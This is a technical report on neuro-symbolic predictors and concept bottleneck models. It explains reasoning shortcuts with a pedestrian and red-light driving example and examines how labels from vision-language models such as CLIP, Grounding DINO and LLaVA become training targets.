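# Vision-language models as concept annotators for neuro-symbolic training

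## Concepts, logical rules and reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. One common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, splits a classification task into two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor estimates which concepts from a fixed list apply to an input, usually an image. Concepts are properties that people can name, such as the presence of a red light. Then the inference layer derives the answer from those concepts, using logical rules written in advance.

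This approach is attractive because the rules can encode traffic law or a safety constraint, and a person can look up which concepts led to a decision. Much of this depends on the concepts meaning what their names suggest, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A network can get every answer right with the wrong concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. The standard remedy is to have people label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. In recent years researchers have tried a cheaper substitute, in which a vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text together, supplies the labels. It is unclear in advance whether these labels remove the shortcuts or pass the VLM's recurring mistakes on to the network.

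### Training on task labels

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), illustrates the problem with a driving task in which a car must decide from a camera image whether to stop or go. The example still works when reduced to two concepts, "a pedestrian is present" and "a red light is present". The rule is to stop if either is present and otherwise to go.

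Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. DeepProbLog, probably the best-known system of this type, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts from which the rule derives "stop". These are all the combinations except the one with neither concept present, so if the two estimates are independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Training compares this probability with the task label, which is the correct action for the image, and adjusts the extractor to make that action more probable. The extractor never receives a label showing that the image contained a red light.

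Swapping the two numbers, so that the extractor puts 0.2 on a red light and 0.9 on a pedestrian, again gives a 0.92 probability of stopping. If the image shows a red light over an empty street, the first extractor is roughly right and the second is badly wrong, yet both score the same on the training objective.

Other architectures handle the rules differently. For example, the semantic loss turns them into a penalty during training, and Logic Tensor Networks translate them into fuzzy logic. These choices matter when the extractor is uncertain. When it puts all its probability on one combination of concepts, all these systems return the same answer as ordinary logic. They therefore share the same deterministic shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey, and switching between them does not remove those shortcuts.

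*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concepts. A shortcut is therefore already an optimum of the training objective, unlike an undertrained network, which can still improve with more training.

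### Counting the shortcuts

With so few concepts, we can list every way the extractor can be wrong. Each traffic situation is a pair (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A map α assigns to each true situation g the pair that the extractor reports. The map gets every task label right when β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data, where β is the rule. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) calls such maps label-preserving. The map that leaves every situation unchanged has the intended meaning, and every other label-preserving map is a shortcut.

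The rule gives "go" for the empty road, and (0,0) is the only pair with that answer, so the empty road must map to (0,0). The other three situations all give "stop", as do the other three pairs, so each of these situations can map to any of those three pairs. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps with perfect task accuracy, of which 26 are wrong.

| True situation (pedestrian, red light) | Action | Reports that fit the task label | Reports that also fit a correct red-light label | Reports that fit correct labels for both |
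|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | stop | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (0,1), (1,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,0) | stop | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | stop | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (0,1), (1,1) | (1,1) |
| Number of maps | | 27 | 4 | 1 |

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the general formula. Each label multiplies the count by M to the power M, where M is the number of concept combinations that lead to that label. For the driving rule, this gives 1¹ × 3³, or 27. The count grows very fast. For the parity of three bits, where four combinations lead to each of two labels, it is 4⁴ × 4⁴, or 65,536.

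Correct labels for the red light alone leave 4 of the 27 maps, the intended one and three shortcuts. When no red light is present and the car must stop, the extractor must report a pedestrian, because the rule allows no other reason to stop. At a red light, the rule is satisfied whatever the extractor reports about pedestrians, so the pedestrian concept remains unconstrained. One shortcut never reports a pedestrian at a red light, another always does, and the third reports one only when none is present. Correct labels for both concepts leave only the intended map.

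These counts rest on the idealised assumptions that the image determines which concepts are present, the concepts determine the action, the extractor is flexible enough to realise any map, and all four situations occur in the training data. Gaps in the data allow more shortcuts. If the training images never show a pedestrian at a red light, the extractor can map that situation to any of the four concept pairs, and the count rises from 27 to 36. More informative task labels would allow fewer shortcuts, and four separate labels (neither, pedestrian only, red light only and both) would eliminate them. Shortcuts arise in the driving task because the rule treats its two concepts as interchangeable, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to such symmetries in the constraints.

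The number of possible shortcuts doesn't predict whether training will find one, since a network could still learn the correct map. In experiments, networks mostly learn a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues trained three architectures to add two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data, and kept only runs with near-perfect likelihood, 30 for each architecture. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut. When the researchers forced the network to process each digit separately, the share fell to zero.

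That last result suggests a remedy that needs no concept labels, and it would work in the driving example too. If the pedestrian output depended only on pedestrians and the red-light output only on red lights, only the correct map would remain. But a driving network receives the whole scene. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, separating it requires either bounding boxes from people, which are rarely available, or a segmentation tool, which adds noise.

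### What a shortcut spares and what it damages

A reasoning shortcut is acceptable if the only goal is correct actions on familiar data. It does not lower task accuracy, so task accuracy cannot reveal it. Systems that apply the rules at prediction time also still comply with them, because the inference layer returns only actions that follow from the concepts it receives, correct or not.

A reasoning shortcut can make the explanation for a decision wrong even when the decision is right. If an extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car will correctly stop for a pedestrian crossing an otherwise clear road, but the explanation will be a red light that isn't there. Formal verification has a similar problem. An engineer may validly prove that the vehicle always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but the proof applies to whatever the extractor labels "pedestrian", which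 may not be actual pedestrians.

Reusing the extractor under different rules causes the most serious damage. Marconato and colleagues describe an autonomous ambulance that reuses the ordinary car's concepts but may ignore red lights in an emergency. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would perform perfectly on the original task, but in an emergency it would send the ambulance straight at them.

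The ambulance example also shows why leaving 4 possible maps is much worse than leaving 1. One of the shortcuts that remain even with perfect red-light labels never reports a pedestrian at a red light. An ordinary car with this defect still acts correctly because it stops for the light anyway. An ambulance drives through red lights, so the same defect can make it fail to stop for a pedestrian.

### Human concept labels

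Concept labels work because they change which solutions are optimal. Training adds a penalty for each concept on which the extractor differs from the annotator, so an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights no longer has the same loss as the correct one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that in digit addition, nine pairs of digits add up to 10, and that the sum alone doesn't show which pair is correct. One labelled image per digit can resolve this ambiguity by showing what each digit looks like.

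Handwritten digits are an easy case because images of the same digit look alike and the network can process them one at a time. When a network cannot process objects separately, labels for some situations may not determine how it interprets the others. If people label both concepts only on images from one of the three "stop" situations, the formula of Marconato and colleagues leaves 9 maps, and labelling two of the situations leaves 3. In the worst case, annotators have to cover every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new concept. I would not put much weight on the worst case, because a network that recognises a pedestrian on a clear road will often recognise one next to a red light too, although the theory does not guarantee it.

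On real driving data, human concept labels greatly improve concept prediction but leave many errors. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect model. With task labels alone, the system scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With human concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. An extractor trained only on the concept labels reached a similar concept score of 60.3, so most of the remaining error seems to come from image difficulty and label quality rather than from shortcuts.

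Label quality certainly played a part for one action, "turn left". On many images, human annotators had marked the concepts needed for this action as absent when they were present, and every version of the model then predicted them as absent. Machine annotators raise the same concern, because a network learns a mistake that is repeated across many similar images.

Such labels take a lot of work to collect. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used 11,788 bird photographs, each labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, or about 1.3 million judgements in total. The judgements were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote by species: if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. The resulting labels describe the species and not necessarily the bird in the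 picture. Labelling their other dataset, some 36,000 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, required radiologists. Most applications have no concept labels, and a team that adds a concept has to go back to the annotators for the whole dataset.

### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the evidence on machine labels comes from concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which are closely related to neuro-symbolic predictors. Koh and colleagues define a CBM as a model that computes its answer as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concepts and f maps those concepts to the answer. Because the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction. The original CBM trains on inputs with both task labels and human concept labels. The functions g and f can be trained separately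 or jointly, and in joint training a weight λ sets how much the concept labels count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary neural network whose concepts need not match their names.

A neuro-symbolic predictor uses rules f that are fixed before training starts, whereas a CBM learns f from data, usually as a set of linear weights. A CBM can therefore predict correctly with more kinds of wrong concepts. Suppose the red-light concept is inverted, so that it is active when there is no red light. The fixed driving rule would expose the error, because the car would stop on an empty road. A learned layer can put a negative weight on the inverted concept and still get every action right. The survey by Marconato and colleagues calls such combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules joint reasoning shortcuts, and reports that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts.

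Fixed rules also help detect bad labels. If an annotator finds neither a pedestrian nor a red light in an image whose task label is "stop", the rule exposes the contradiction. A CBM has no predefined rule for the labels to contradict. Results on CBMs are therefore good evidence about how machine labels affect concepts, but weaker evidence about their effect when fixed rules can catch some of the errors.

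### Vision-language models as annotators

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) includes in its comparison all three main kinds of VLM that researchers use in place of human annotators.

CLIP is a contrastive model with one encoder for images and one for text. It is trained to give matching images and captions similar encodings, and mismatched ones dissimilar encodings. To annotate a concept, one encodes the image and a description such as "a pedestrian on the road" and computes the cosine similarity between the two encodings. Someone must still decide what similarity score, if any, is high enough to count the concept as present.

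Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary object detector, which means it searches for whatever a text phrase describes, not only for categories fixed in advance. It returns a bounding box with each label, so users can see which part of the image triggered the label and discard doubtful detections.

LLaVA is a generative model that answers questions about images in words. Researchers can ask it whether a pedestrian is present and record the answer as a label. Its many successors, including general-purpose chat models that accept images, can do the same.

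All of these take the concept as ordinary text, so adding a concept requires a new phrase and some computing time rather than another annotation campaign. The survey by Marconato and colleagues also gives some reason to expect decent labels. It suggests that a model can hardly match huge numbers of images to their captions without separating elementary properties such as colour and shape. But it also cites findings that VLMs get some basic visual concepts wrong, so label quality needs to be checked for each concept.

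A VLM-CBM is a CBM that gets its concept labels or scores from a VLM. In some VLM-CBMs, the VLM is used only during training. It annotates the training images, and a separate concept extractor, the student, learns from the annotations. Debole and colleagues describe two systems of this type: Label-free CBM, which trains its student on CLIP scores, and VLG-CBM, which uses detections from Grounding DINO. In other VLM-CBMs, the VLM itself recognises the concepts in every new image. LaBo and Post-hoc CBM apply their linear layer directly to CLIP's similarity scores, so CLIP has to run for every prediction.

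When the VLM runs at prediction time, its errors are the system's errors. A separate student network trained on the VLM's labels can learn concepts that are better or worse than those labels.

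## How a vision-language model's output becomes a training target

A VLM returns similarity scores, bounding boxes or sentences. To train a concept extractor on these outputs, developers choose which concepts to ask about, convert the VLM's output into a number for each image and concept, and pick a loss that compares the extractor's output with those numbers. They then fit the layer that computes the answer, unless fixed rules already compute it. The basic designs date from 2022 to 2024, and the newer systems described below each change one or two of these steps.

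### Choosing the vocabulary

Fixed rules leave little choice of concepts. The driving rule mentions pedestrians and red lights, so the annotator has to look for those, and we can choose only how to word them. "A red light" might also match a car's brake lights, so "a red traffic light" is probably better. A CBM learns its final layer, so it can work with almost any list of concepts. Most VLM-CBMs get their list from a language model.

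Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, set the pattern. They gave GPT-3 the name of each class and asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The resulting list was noisy, so they filtered it:

- They deleted phrases of more than 30 characters.
- They deleted any concept whose text embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a class name, because a concept "crow" does not explain why a model answered "crow".
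- They deleted near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.9 to a concept already on the list.
- They averaged each concept's five highest CLIP scores on the training images and deleted the concept if the average fell below a cut-off, which they set separately for each dataset.

The finished models had 211 concepts for 200 bird species and 4,505 for ImageNet. The last filter is meant to remove concepts that don't occur in the images, but it uses the same CLIP model that later supplies the scores, so a concept that CLIP confidently misidentifies will pass.

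Language models also list things that no camera can record. Debole and colleagues looked through the filtered vocabularies that earlier papers had used for bird photographs and found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". CLIP returns a score for any text paired with any image, even "rasping voice" paired with a photograph. A model trained on those scores has a "rasping voice" concept that responds to something unknown in the photograph.

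Other designs draw their concepts from different sources. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph with entries such as "a cat has whiskers". He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *V2C-CBM*, built their list without a language model. They combined common English words into short phrases such as "red apple", compared these with unlabelled web-style images that resembled each class, and kept the phrases that CLIP matched most often. This removes long-winded and non-visual concepts, although what counts as visible again depends on CLIP.

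LaBo, the system that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced, selects from a much larger pool. It collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, splits them into short phrases and removes class names. From the candidates S for a class it then picks a fixed number of phrases C that make the following score as high as possible:

F(C) = a · Σ D(c) + b · Σ max cos(s, c)

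The first sum adds up D(c) over the selected phrases c. D(c) is high when a phrase's CLIP scores concentrate on few classes. To compute it, LaBo averages the scores over each class's training images, rescales the averages to sum to 1 across classes, and takes the negative entropy. With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally gets D = −0.69, and a phrase that matches only one gets the maximum of 0. The second sum adds up each candidate s's similarity to the closest selected phrase. This keeps LaBo from choosing ten versions of "black wings". The numbers a and b weight the two sums.

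D(c) is high for any phrase whose scores separate the classes, even if the phrase doesn't describe the difference between them. A concept chosen this way can therefore be very useful for classification but wrongly named.

### Using CLIP's scores directly

Filling in a table of CLIP scores, with a row for each image and a column for each phrase, takes little compute because CLIP only has to encode each image and each phrase once. Debole and colleagues used 4,800 training photographs of birds and 112 concepts, so 4,912 encodings are enough to produce all 537,600 scores.

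LaBo uses an image's row of scores as its concept layer, so only the linear layer on top needs training. Yang and colleagues pass this layer's weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a higher concept score can only raise a class's score. They also start training with larger weights between a class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it, which helps when there are only one or two labelled images per class.

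Post-hoc CBM treats a concept as a direction in the embedding space of an existing network. If f(x) is the embedding of an image and c the vector for a concept, the concept's value is f(x)·c / ‖c‖², which measures how far the embedding extends in that direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtain the vector either by training a linear classifier on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, or by taking CLIP's text embedding of a word such as "stripes". The text embedding requires no labelled images, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it only works if the network is CLIP's own image encoder, since other networks don't share an embedding space with the text. Dividing by ‖c‖² only rescales each concept, and Debole and colleagues consider this version of Post-hoc CBM equivalent to LaBo.

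Post-hoc CBM can also include a second linear predictor that goes straight from the embedding to the answer and makes up for whatever the concepts miss. This recovers most of the original network's accuracy, but part of the answer then no longer depends on any concept, which defeats much of the purpose of a bottleneck.

### Training a student on the scores

Label-free CBM can use any image network, including one that has never seen text. Oikarinen and colleagues keep the network fixed and learn a matrix that maps its features to one output per concept. For each concept they collect the student's outputs on all training images in a list q, and CLIP's scores on the same images in a list P. They rescale both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and compute the cosine of the angle between the results:

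sim(q, P) = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖)

The training loss is minus the sum of these similarities over all concepts. Cubing gives the extreme images more weight. An image two standard deviations above average gets an entry of 8, against 1 for an image one standard deviation above, so the student mainly has to agree with CLIP about which images match the phrase unusually well. (Cubing preserves the sign, so unusually poor matches gain weight too.)

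Because of the rescaling, the loss does not depend on the absolute level of the student's outputs. Doubling all the student's "red light" outputs, or adding ten to them, does not change the loss. The student therefore learns how images compare on "red light", but not the threshold at which a red light counts as present. The linear layer of a CBM can learn that threshold from the task labels, but a fixed logical rule cannot because it has no parameters to train.

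After training, Oikarinen and colleagues drop every concept whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45. This removes concepts that the student failed to copy from CLIP, but it doesn't test whether CLIP was right. The whole procedure took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single GPU, depending on the dataset.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cubed-cosine loss and uses it at two levels. GPT-4 groups the classes into broader ones, such as "dog" for border collies, and writes separate concept lists for the broad and narrow classes. Two concept layers, one for each level, then learn from CLIP in parallel. An added loss encourages both layers to rely on the same region of the image, and another penalises contradictory answers such as "golden retriever" together with "cat". These two losses make the levels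 consistent with each other, but CLIP still supplies all the concept scores, so a CLIP error that affects both levels can go unpenalised.

### Why a similarity score is not a probability

CLIP's scores are cosine similarities, which can be negative, and its training on matching and mismatched captions doesn't make a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance that the concept is present. Typical scores can also differ from phrase to phrase. The table below illustrates the resulting problem with invented scores for six dashcam images.

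| Image | What it contains | Score for "a red light" | Score for "a pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| B | red light | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| C | red light | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| D | pedestrian | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| E | neither | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| F | neither | 0.21 | 0.14 |

If we treated the scores as probabilities and gave them to the driving rule, the probability of stopping for image A would be 1 − (0.71 × 0.78) ≈ 0.45. The car would be slightly more likely to drive on than to stop, even with a red light and a pedestrian in front of it.

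No single cut-off works for both red lights and pedestrians here. With a cut-off of 0.25, the model gets every red light right but detects no pedestrians. Lowering it to 0.18 makes every pedestrian label correct, but the model then detects a red light in all six images. Each concept needs its own cut-off, which is hard to choose without human labels.

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) use clustering to turn scores into binary labels. Their model arranges its concepts in a causal graph, and training it requires a label for every concept. For a set of chest x-rays without such labels, they took concepts from GPT-4o and scores from CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, then applied two-means clustering to the scores. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each score to the nearer one, moves each centre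 to the average of its scores, and repeats until nothing changes. On the invented red-light scores, it ends with centres at 0.28 and 0.22, so the boundary is 0.25. For pedestrians, the centres are 0.21 and 0.15, so the boundary is 0.18. With these boundaries, all twelve labels are correct.

I chose easy numbers for that example. Two-means clustering always returns two groups, even if the concept never occurs. If no image contains a cyclist and the scores for "a cyclist" are 0.17, 0.17, 0.16, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12, the algorithm will label three of the six images as containing one. De Felice and colleagues guard against this by dropping concepts whose highest score on the training images is below 0.2. That would remove "a cyclist", but it would also remove any concept that is present but whose phrase happens to score low. "A pedestrian", with a highest score of 0.22, only just passes. Clustering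 can also miss rare concepts. If one image in a hundred shows a pedestrian, splitting the large pedestrian-free group in half will often satisfy the algorithm's criterion better than separating out the few real cases.

Debole and colleagues needed binary labels to compare CLIP with human annotators, so they trained a logistic regression for each concept on CLIP's embeddings. This can find a sensible boundary, but it requires some images with known labels, and machine annotation was supposed to avoid that manual labelling. For concepts that exclude one another, such as the possible colours of a floor, they marked the highest-scoring one as present. That method doesn't work for pedestrians and red lights, which can occur in any combination.

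### Labels and boxes from a detector

An object detector avoids part of this problem because it either draws a box or doesn't. VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) takes its candidate concepts from a language model, as Label-free CBM does, and then uses Grounding DINO to find them. It discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold and labels a concept as present if at least one of its boxes remains. Concepts with no remaining boxes in the whole dataset are removed from the vocabulary. The threshold still has to be chosen, and Debole and colleagues set it to 0.15 when they ran the system, which is fairly permissive.

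The labels are now zeros and ones, so the student can train on them with binary cross-entropy, as it would on human labels. If a concept has label c and the student assigns it probability p, the loss is −log p when c = 1 and −log(1 − p) when c = 0.

VLG-CBM also uses the boxes to crop images during training. It sometimes replaces an image with the contents of one box and changes the target to that box's concept alone. A student that has to recognise a black wing from a crop of the wing can rely less on the branch or sky behind the bird. However, if the crop also shows stripes, the target still marks stripes as absent.

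VLG-CBM runs the detector only on the concepts listed for the image's own class. This saves computation and prevents many false detections, but it makes the concept labels depend on the task label. If the language model lists "black beak" for crows but omits it for another black-beaked species, every photograph of that species gets a negative label for that concept.

In the driving task, a language model would probably list red lights under "stop" but not under "go". The detector would then never check for a red light in a "go" image. The labels on all the "go" images would agree with the rule, but that agreement would not be evidence that the detector had labeled them correctly.

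### Asking the model in words

The most direct approach is to ask a generative VLM whether an image contains each concept. Debole and colleagues built a simple baseline this way with LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that runs locally. For each image and concept, they give the model the image's class and ask whether the image contains the concept, requesting only "Yes" or "No". If the model replies with anything else, they prompt it again for a yes-or-no answer. If that also fails, the concept gets the label 0. They then train a student network on the answers with cross-entropy.

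Labeling with LLaVA is slow because LLaVA, unlike CLIP, has to answer a separate question for each of the 537,600 pairs of bird photographs and concepts. The recorded answers also have no confidence scores, so uncertain labels can't be filtered out. When LLaVA fails to follow the instructions, the dataset marks the concept as absent, even though it may be present in the photograph. If LLaVA fails more often on some concepts or images than on others, the resulting errors will be systematic.

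I think the class name in the prompt is the bigger worry. One test task is to predict a celebrity's gender from concepts such as a moustache or lipstick. The prompt gives the gender before the question about the moustache, so the model could answer from a stereotype, with little use of the image. The concept label would then contain information about gender that didn't come from the concept, which is leakage. Leaving out the class name would avoid this, although the name may help a weak model with unfamiliar images.

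*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* describes LangCBM, a 2026 design that removes the separate student. The VLM writes a description of the concepts in the image, and a lightweight second stage extracts the concepts from the text and predicts the class. The VLM learns to write these descriptions through supervised fine-tuning, optionally followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning requires examples of correct output, so this design also needs a source of labels.

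### Fitting the final layer

In most VLM-CBMs, the concept extractor is finished before the final layer starts training. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM both fit a linear layer from concepts to classes with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues adjusted the penalty until each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights, and Srivastava and colleagues recommend reducing that to an average of five.

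One reason is that people can read a short explanation. Another is that a linear layer with enough concepts doesn't need them to mean anything. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a concept layer made of k random directions on top of a d-dimensional image embedding. Take any linear classifier on the embedding, with weights w. The best linear layer on the random concepts reproduces its output with an expected squared error of at most

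s · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where s is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. Once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, nothing is lost. With a large vocabulary, then, high task accuracy is no sign that the concepts are right.

A sparse final layer, which allows only a few concepts per class, makes random concepts less useful. With a CLIP image encoder on ImageNet, random concepts gave 18.0% accuracy at a limit of five per class, compared with an average of 39.6% over limits from 5 to 30. The restriction is less effective if the backbone was already trained on the task. On bird photographs, with a backbone trained on the same species, random concepts still reached 68.9% at five per class.

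### Combining machine labels with fixed rules

A neuro-symbolic model has no final layer to fit, so the labels only enter through the training of the extractor. The simplest option is to train the extractor on the labels alone and apply the rules afterwards. It then never learns from the task labels, and copies the annotator as well as it can. The alternative is to train on both at once, as in the joint training of Koh and colleagues. They used a learned final layer, but their weighted sum carries over to fixed rules:

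loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · (average cross-entropy between the extractor and the concept labels)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the rules give to the correct action y, and λ is again the weight on the concept labels. The average can leave out any concept or image without a label.

Raw similarity scores make poor targets because cross-entropy with a target between 0 and 1 is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target. If image A's score of 0.29 were the target, the extractor would learn to assign a probability of 29% to a plainly visible red light.

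In the earlier example of a red light over an empty street, both extractors put the probability of stopping at 0.92. One assigns 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and the other swaps these numbers. The first term is 0.08 for both. If the annotator correctly reports a red light and no pedestrian, the second term is 0.16 for the accurate extractor and 1.96 for the swapped one. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.25 and 2.04, so training now favours the right concepts.

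If the annotator mistakes the red light for a pedestrian, the two totals switch, and training favours the swapped extractor. Lowering λ narrows the gap between them but doesn't reverse it, because both extractors satisfy the rule equally well.

The rule only counteracts the labels when they contradict it, as when the annotator reports neither concept in this "stop" image. The labels then push both probabilities towards zero, while the rule requires at least one of them to be high. If this were the only image, the loss would be lowest when the probability of stopping is 2 / (2 + λ). That is 0.95 for λ = 0.1, 0.67 for λ = 1 and 0.17 for λ = 10, so λ effectively sets whether the prediction follows the rule or the annotator's labels. Even with a small λ, this image gives no reason to raise the probability of a red light rather than that of a pedestrian, because both ways of reaching 0.95 have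 the same loss.

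## Theory: which annotation errors the rules can expose

A fixed rule can expose a VLM's labelling mistake when the wrong concept labels imply the wrong action. Mistakes from which the rule still derives the correct action are label-preserving, and the rule cannot expose them. The driving example is small enough to sort every possible mistake into one of these two groups and to work out what a concept extractor learns from each one. The calculations for that example below are original to this report, but they use published definitions and loss functions.

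They make the same idealised assumptions as the earlier count of 27 maps (complete rules, an unrestricted network and all four situations in the data) and also assume that the task labels are correct. The end of the section relaxes these assumptions.

### Twelve possible mistakes

An annotator can mistake each of the four situations for any of the other three, which makes 12 possible mistakes.

| True situation (pedestrian, red light) | Action | Wrong reports that contradict the action | Wrong reports that fit the action |
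|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | none |
| (0,1) | stop | (0,0) | (1,0), (1,1) |
| (1,0) | stop | (0,0) | (0,1), (1,1) |
| (1,1) | stop | (0,0) | (0,1), (1,0) |
| Number of mistakes | | 6 | 6 |

The rule exposes every mistake on an empty road. In the other situations it exposes a mistake only if the annotator reports neither concept.

Other rules expose a different share of mistakes. If M concept combinations lead to the same label, the rule cannot expose the M × (M − 1) mistakes that swap one of them for another. Adding two digits gives 9,900 possible mistakes, of which 570, about 6%, leave the sum unchanged. Misreading just one digit always changes the sum, so the rule exposes every such mistake. The parity of three bits also exposes every mistake on a single bit, even though it allows 65,536 label-preserving maps. The number of shortcuts is therefore a poor guide to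 how many isolated labelling mistakes a rule will expose.

The rule can also expose a mistake without determining how to correct it. If the annotator reports neither concept in a "stop" image, there are three possible corrections, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. If it reports a pedestrian in a "go" image, the only possible correction is (0,0).

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used the same kind of contradiction to estimate classifiers' accuracy without labelled data. When several classifiers together violate a logical constraint, at least one must be wrong. The method also treats agreement between classifiers as a sign that they are right. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real data sets. Agreement is weaker evidence when classifiers share a source of error, as a student model does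 with the VLM that labelled its training data.

Besides making single mistakes, a VLM may repeat the same mistake on every image of a certain kind. If it always gives the same report for the same situation, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible annotators, and 27 of them never contradict the rule. These are the same 27 maps that reach perfect task accuracy. One is correct and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts, so the reasoning shortcuts are exactly the consistently wrong annotators that the rule can't catch.

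### Reporting pedestrians as red lights

A VLM might report a red light and no pedestrian whenever an image shows a pedestrian. It would then label the empty road (0,0) and the other three situations (0,1). All four labels imply the correct action.

The training loss is the same as in the previous section, except that a weight w multiplies the sum of the two concept losses instead of their average, so w = λ/2. An extractor that copies the VLM has zero task loss and zero concept loss. An extractor that recognises pedestrians correctly also has zero task loss, but its concept loss is infinite if it is certain, because it assigns zero probability to the VLM's labels. The shortcut is therefore the only optimum for any positive w.

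Training with task labels alone could have found the correct map, which was one of 27 equally good solutions, but the VLM's labels rule it out.

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 formula for concept supervision counts the maps that reproduce the true concept values wherever labels exist, so it assumes the labels are correct. If we replace the true values with a VLM's reports on all four situations and keep the task labels, the count is one when the reports obey the rule and zero when they don't. When the count is one, the remaining map is the VLM's own, whether or not its reports are correct.

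These labels also remove a useful warning sign. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a way to detect shortcuts without concept labels, by training several extractors and comparing them. When trained on task labels alone, one extractor may report pedestrians as red lights and another may report red lights as pedestrians, so their disagreement marks both concepts as unreliable. If all of them train on this VLM's labels, they learn the same wrong answer and no longer disagree.

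The labels themselves still contain a clue, because "pedestrian" is never active. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* assumes that the intended mapping is one-to-one, with every concept represented exactly once. A similar requirement in the driving task, that different situations receive different labels, would leave 6 of the 27 maps and rule out this VLM. It would not rule out a VLM that consistently swapped the two names, though that mistake seems less likely.

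Adding rules can also expose more errors. Suppose each image were labelled with the correct action for both an ordinary car and the ambulance in an emergency, which stops only for pedestrians. Only 2 of the 12 mistakes would then remain hidden, both confusing a lone pedestrian with a pedestrian at a red light. The survey also suggests adding green lights to the concepts, with a rule that red and green exclude each other. If a VLM then annotated a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light, its annotations would violate this rule, provided it also annotated the green light.

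### Always missing a lone pedestrian

A VLM might detect pedestrians at red lights but miss every pedestrian when there is no red light. Each image with a missed pedestrian then has the concept labels "no pedestrian" and "no red light" but the task label "stop", and no extractor can fit all three labels.

Let p and r be the extractor's probabilities for a pedestrian and a red light in such an image. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that neither is present is q = (1 − p)(1 − r). The task loss is −log(1 − q). The concept labels contribute −log(1 − p) − log(1 − r), which is −log q. The total is

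L = −log(1 − q) − w log q

Its derivative, 1/(1 − q) − w/q, is zero at q = w/(1 + w), so the model's probability of stopping is 1/(1 + w). This is the same compromise as in the previous section, but it now applies to every lone pedestrian instead of a single contradictory image. The probability of stopping is 50% when w = 1, and driving on becomes more probable than stopping when w is above 1.

The loss depends on p and r only through q, so it does not determine which concept should account for the stop. With w = 1, the loss is the same whether the extractor assigns 0.5 to a pedestrian and 0 to a red light, the reverse, or about 0.29 to each.

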